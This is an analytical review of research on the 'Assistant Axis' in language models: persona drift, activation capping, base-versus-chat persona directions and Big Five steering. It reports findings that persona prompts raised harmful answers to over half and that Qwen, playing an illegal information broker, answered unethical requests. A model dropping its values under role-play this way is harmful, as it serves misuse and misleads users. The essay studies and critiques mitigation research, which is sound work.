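The content of a user's message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. But this pattern could also arise if messages about grief and messages about code come from different conversations, and each conversation stays in its own part of the axis. An experimenter could test this by inserting the same message into both kinds of conversation.

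One case study comes close to such a test. Qwen first played a broker of illegal financial information and answered unethical requests. When the user asked ordinary how-to questions, its activations moved back toward the Assistant. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs. This supports the explanation that Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade faster in practical dialogues because practical requests bring back the Assistant.

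### Activation capping

Constant steering toward the Assistant could make a model less capable, so the researchers developed a method that acts only when the model moves too far away. Activation capping changes the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activations h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the position up to 5. The formula doesn't change the part of the activations at right angles to the axis.

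The researchers set τ close to the typical position of the default Assistant and applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. The best settings reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with little or no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The researchers chose those settings after trying many on prompts of this kind, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. When they replayed the conversations with distressed and deluded users, the capped models gave more careful answers.

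A cap like this could be a drawback for simulating people. With capping, Qwen still took the role of the information broker but steered customers toward legal alternatives or refused their requests. It kept some of the character's voice but not its values, as GPT-4.1 did when it played Voldemort from biographical examples.

### The same directions in a base model

The researchers gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the role-play responses that the chat version had written, recorded the base model's activations and repeated the component analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, or angles of about 22, 30 and 34 degrees. These are very close for vectors with so many dimensions, but the paper's description, "nearly identical", is too strong for the third. Only three of the ten most extreme roles on each component were the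 same in both versions, though small changes can reorder a list of several hundred roles.

The paper also reports that each role's vector had a similarity above 0.99 between the two versions. That figure may mean less than it seems to, because activations usually have a large part in common whatever the text is about, so even two different roles can have very similar vectors. The component analysis subtracts the average role first, so its lower figures are more informative.

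A more basic limitation is that the base model processed text in these characters' voices but didn't generate it. The result shows that the base model represents the differences between the chat model's characters much as the chat model does. It doesn't show which characters the base model would write on its own, how extreme they would be or how easily a prompt could elicit them. Some similarity is also expected because post-training starts from the base model's weights.

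According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers also extracted the axis from base models and found that it looked very similar. The paper makes that comparison only for Gemma, using text written by the chat model. A stricter test would have the base and chat models each write their own responses, with the base model continuing life stories or scenes for the same roles.

In a second experiment, the base models wrote their own text. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B using the axis from the chat versions. The prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". For each prompt and steering strength, the model wrote 400 continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

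Steering toward the Assistant produced more speakers in supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other traits changed differently in the two models:

| Base model | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Agreeableness | Extraversion, neuroticism |
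| Llama 3.1 70B | Agreeableness | Openness |

These are among the few trait results for base models that don't depend on a questionnaire, but the categories match the Big Five only loosely. The judge's instructions put "selfish" and "lazy" under neuroticism, though psychologists would count them as low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. The experiment also measured how often a trait appeared in self-descriptions, not how strong it was, so it doesn't establish the range of trait levels the models can be made to show.

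The trait changes also suggest that the axis captures only part of what post-training does. Serapio-García and colleagues found that chat models scored higher than base models on extraversion and openness, but steering Gemma along the axis lowered extraversion, and steering Llama lowered openness. The very different methods might explain this mismatch, but there is also reason to expect one in principle, because the axis describes how the Assistant differs from other characters inside a chat model. That need not be how the chat model differs from its base model.

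### What a base model passes on to the Assistant

The researchers conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. The steering experiment supports this better than the component analysis does. Adding the axis to a base model favoured a recognisable kind of person, whereas an axis created entirely by post-training should have had no sensible effect or spoiled the text. This result also fits the persona selection model.

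But a direction can have a meaning in the base model even if the Assistant doesn't yet exist there as a complete character. The base model may represent only a "helpful professional", with post-training adding the rest. The openings could also have influenced the result, because many real texts that begin "My job is to" are probably by coaches and therapists advertising their services. Steering with random directions at the same strength would show whether almost any steering makes the model produce these common speakers more often.

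The base models may themselves have inherited part of the Assistant-like direction from earlier chatbots rather than from human consultants. Both models date from 2024, when the internet already contained many conversations with chatbots, and their pretraining text may have included some of these. Repeating the experiment on a base model trained only on older text would help to settle this.

None of these explanations implies that the base model's other characters disappeared. The chat model still had distinct internal states for hundreds of roles, and the base model distinguished those roles in similar ways. This is evidence that post-training leaves more than one personality, but it is weaker evidence against a partial loss, because a model could distinguish a villain from a saint as clearly as before and still write a milder villain.

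### Trait adapters on blends of base and chat weights

Baines and colleagues changed the models' weights by training low-rank adapters to raise or lower each Big Five trait. Across six chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a stronger adapter generally shifted its trait more, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up when combined.

They also tested the adapters on blends of base and chat weights (W):

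W(λ) = W<sub>base</sub> + λ(W<sub>chat</sub> − W<sub>base</sub>)

The blend is the base model at λ = 0 and the chat model at λ = 1. The adapters still worked at λ = 0.25 but had less measurable effect below that. This drop has two possible explanations.

One reading is that the adapters themselves stop working. Baines and colleagues trained them on the chat model, using text in which an AI assistant describes itself as high or low in a trait. An adapter that changes how the Assistant speaks might do little in a model that isn't writing as the Assistant. The trait changes would then depend on something post-training adds, though a quarter of the weight change from post-training is enough to supply it.

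Alternatively, the adapters may still work, with the questionnaire failing to detect their effects. The test requires one of four lettered answers, a format that base models handle badly. Baines and colleagues met this problem in another experiment, with a model trained only on text from before 1930. It answered with digits instead of letters, which made the multiple-choice tests useless. When a judge rated the model's free writing, some of the adapters, including one for low conscientiousness, had clearly changed its character.

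The published results don't decide between the two. Having each blend continue a story or a diary, with and without the adapter, would avoid the questionnaire. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests estimating traits from activations instead, because questionnaire scores are unstable. But its theory assumes that adding a trait's direction to the model brings the score close to the maximum, and that assumption would need checking in a blend close to the base model.

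The result at λ = 0.25 is also easy to overinterpret, because behaviour may change abruptly as λ increases. A blend with a quarter of the weight change could already act much like a chat model. Plotting the blends' ability to follow instructions next to the adapters' effects would show whether both disappear at the same λ.

### Steering compared with prompting for the Big Five

Steering can help show whether a chat model cannot express an extreme trait or the persona prompt was simply too weak. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) compared steering with the P² prompts of Jiang and colleagues in 14 chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

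For each trait, the researchers generated 500 first-person statements that express it, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness, and 500 that express its opposite. They presented each statement as the model's own answer to "Tell me about yourself" and recorded the activations. The steering direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They then increased the steering strength step by step at every layer, stopping when the text was no longer fluent.

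The models said what they would do in everyday situations, for instance on seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog. GPT-5.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for each trait. The overall score is

Φ = (1/5) Σ<sub>t</sub> (μ<sub>t,↑</sub> + 6 − μ<sub>t,↓</sub>)

where μ<sub>t,↑</sub> and μ<sub>t,↓</sub> are the average ratings when the experimenters try to raise and lower trait t. A model whose ratings never move scores 6, so subtracting 6 gives the average inducible range. The table shows this range for three of the models, calculated from the published results.

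| Chat model | P² prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Steering produced a wider range than prompting in 11 of the 14 models, and combining the two produced a wider range than either alone in 13. The paper gives steering's advantage over prompting as 3.6 to 16.4%, but these percentages understate the change in range because they are calculated on a score that starts at 6. The 16.4% figure, for OLMo 3.1 32B, represents a near doubling of the range, from 1.3 to 2.5. A narrow range under one kind of prompt is therefore poor evidence that post-training has removed the extremes.

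The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Blas and colleagues searched for the best layer and steering strength but used a fixed prompting method. A similar search for the best prompt might have narrowed the gap. Earlier studies disagreed about which method works better, and Blas and colleagues attribute at least one result favouring prompting to testing too narrow a range of steering strengths. They found steering's advantage in written answers of up to 64 tokens, so it may not extend to a long scene or conversation.

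Steering can also push a model into states that no ordinary text would produce. The best setting for raising openness in Gemma 3 12B was eight units, or four times the distance between the average statement for the trait and the average statement against it. The answers remained fluent, but a wide range obtained this way doesn't prove that the model already has a character at each extreme. Steering one trait also moved the others. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in ten models, as they tend to in people, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as expected, in only one.

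Blas and colleagues tested no base models and caution that their findings may not apply to them. Their method could be adapted to base models fairly easily, because a base model can continue a first-person statement. Steering the base and chat versions of a model as far as possible while their output stays fluent would give a range of personality profiles that depends less on how well each version follows instructions.

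### How loosely post-training holds a model to the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training moves models toward one region of persona space "but only loosely tethers them to it". The best evidence is behavioural. A short persona prompt raised harmful answers from a few percent to well over half, and ordinary emotional conversations led to replies that developers would not want. Capping reduced both problems, so the model's position on the axis was at least partly responsible for them and did not just reflect the topic.

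Movement along the axis is weaker evidence by itself. The activations come from the text the model is writing, so they will differ between a poem, a few words of comfort and a bug report even if the same helpful character wrote all three. Requests for a literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, but following such requests is part of the Assistant's role. A change in position should count as a loss of the Assistant only if the model's identity, values or judgment also change, as happened in the conversation about AI consciousness.

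The models also seem more firmly tied to the Assistant in some situations than in others. Coding requests kept them close to it, and how-to questions brought Qwen back from a criminal role without any instruction to drop it. "Loosely" describes how easily a prompt or a distressed user can move these models, but it understates how readily they return when the conversation turns to practical tasks.

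The three models were open, moderately sized and used without step-by-step reasoning, and none was among the most capable of its time. Other developers' post-training may make a model harder to move out of its assistant persona, as Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to keep its assistant identity suggests. A model that leaves that persona easily is useful for persona experiments because prompts can still make it play many characters. The position of the default Assistant doesn't show whether those characters are as varied and extreme as the base model's.
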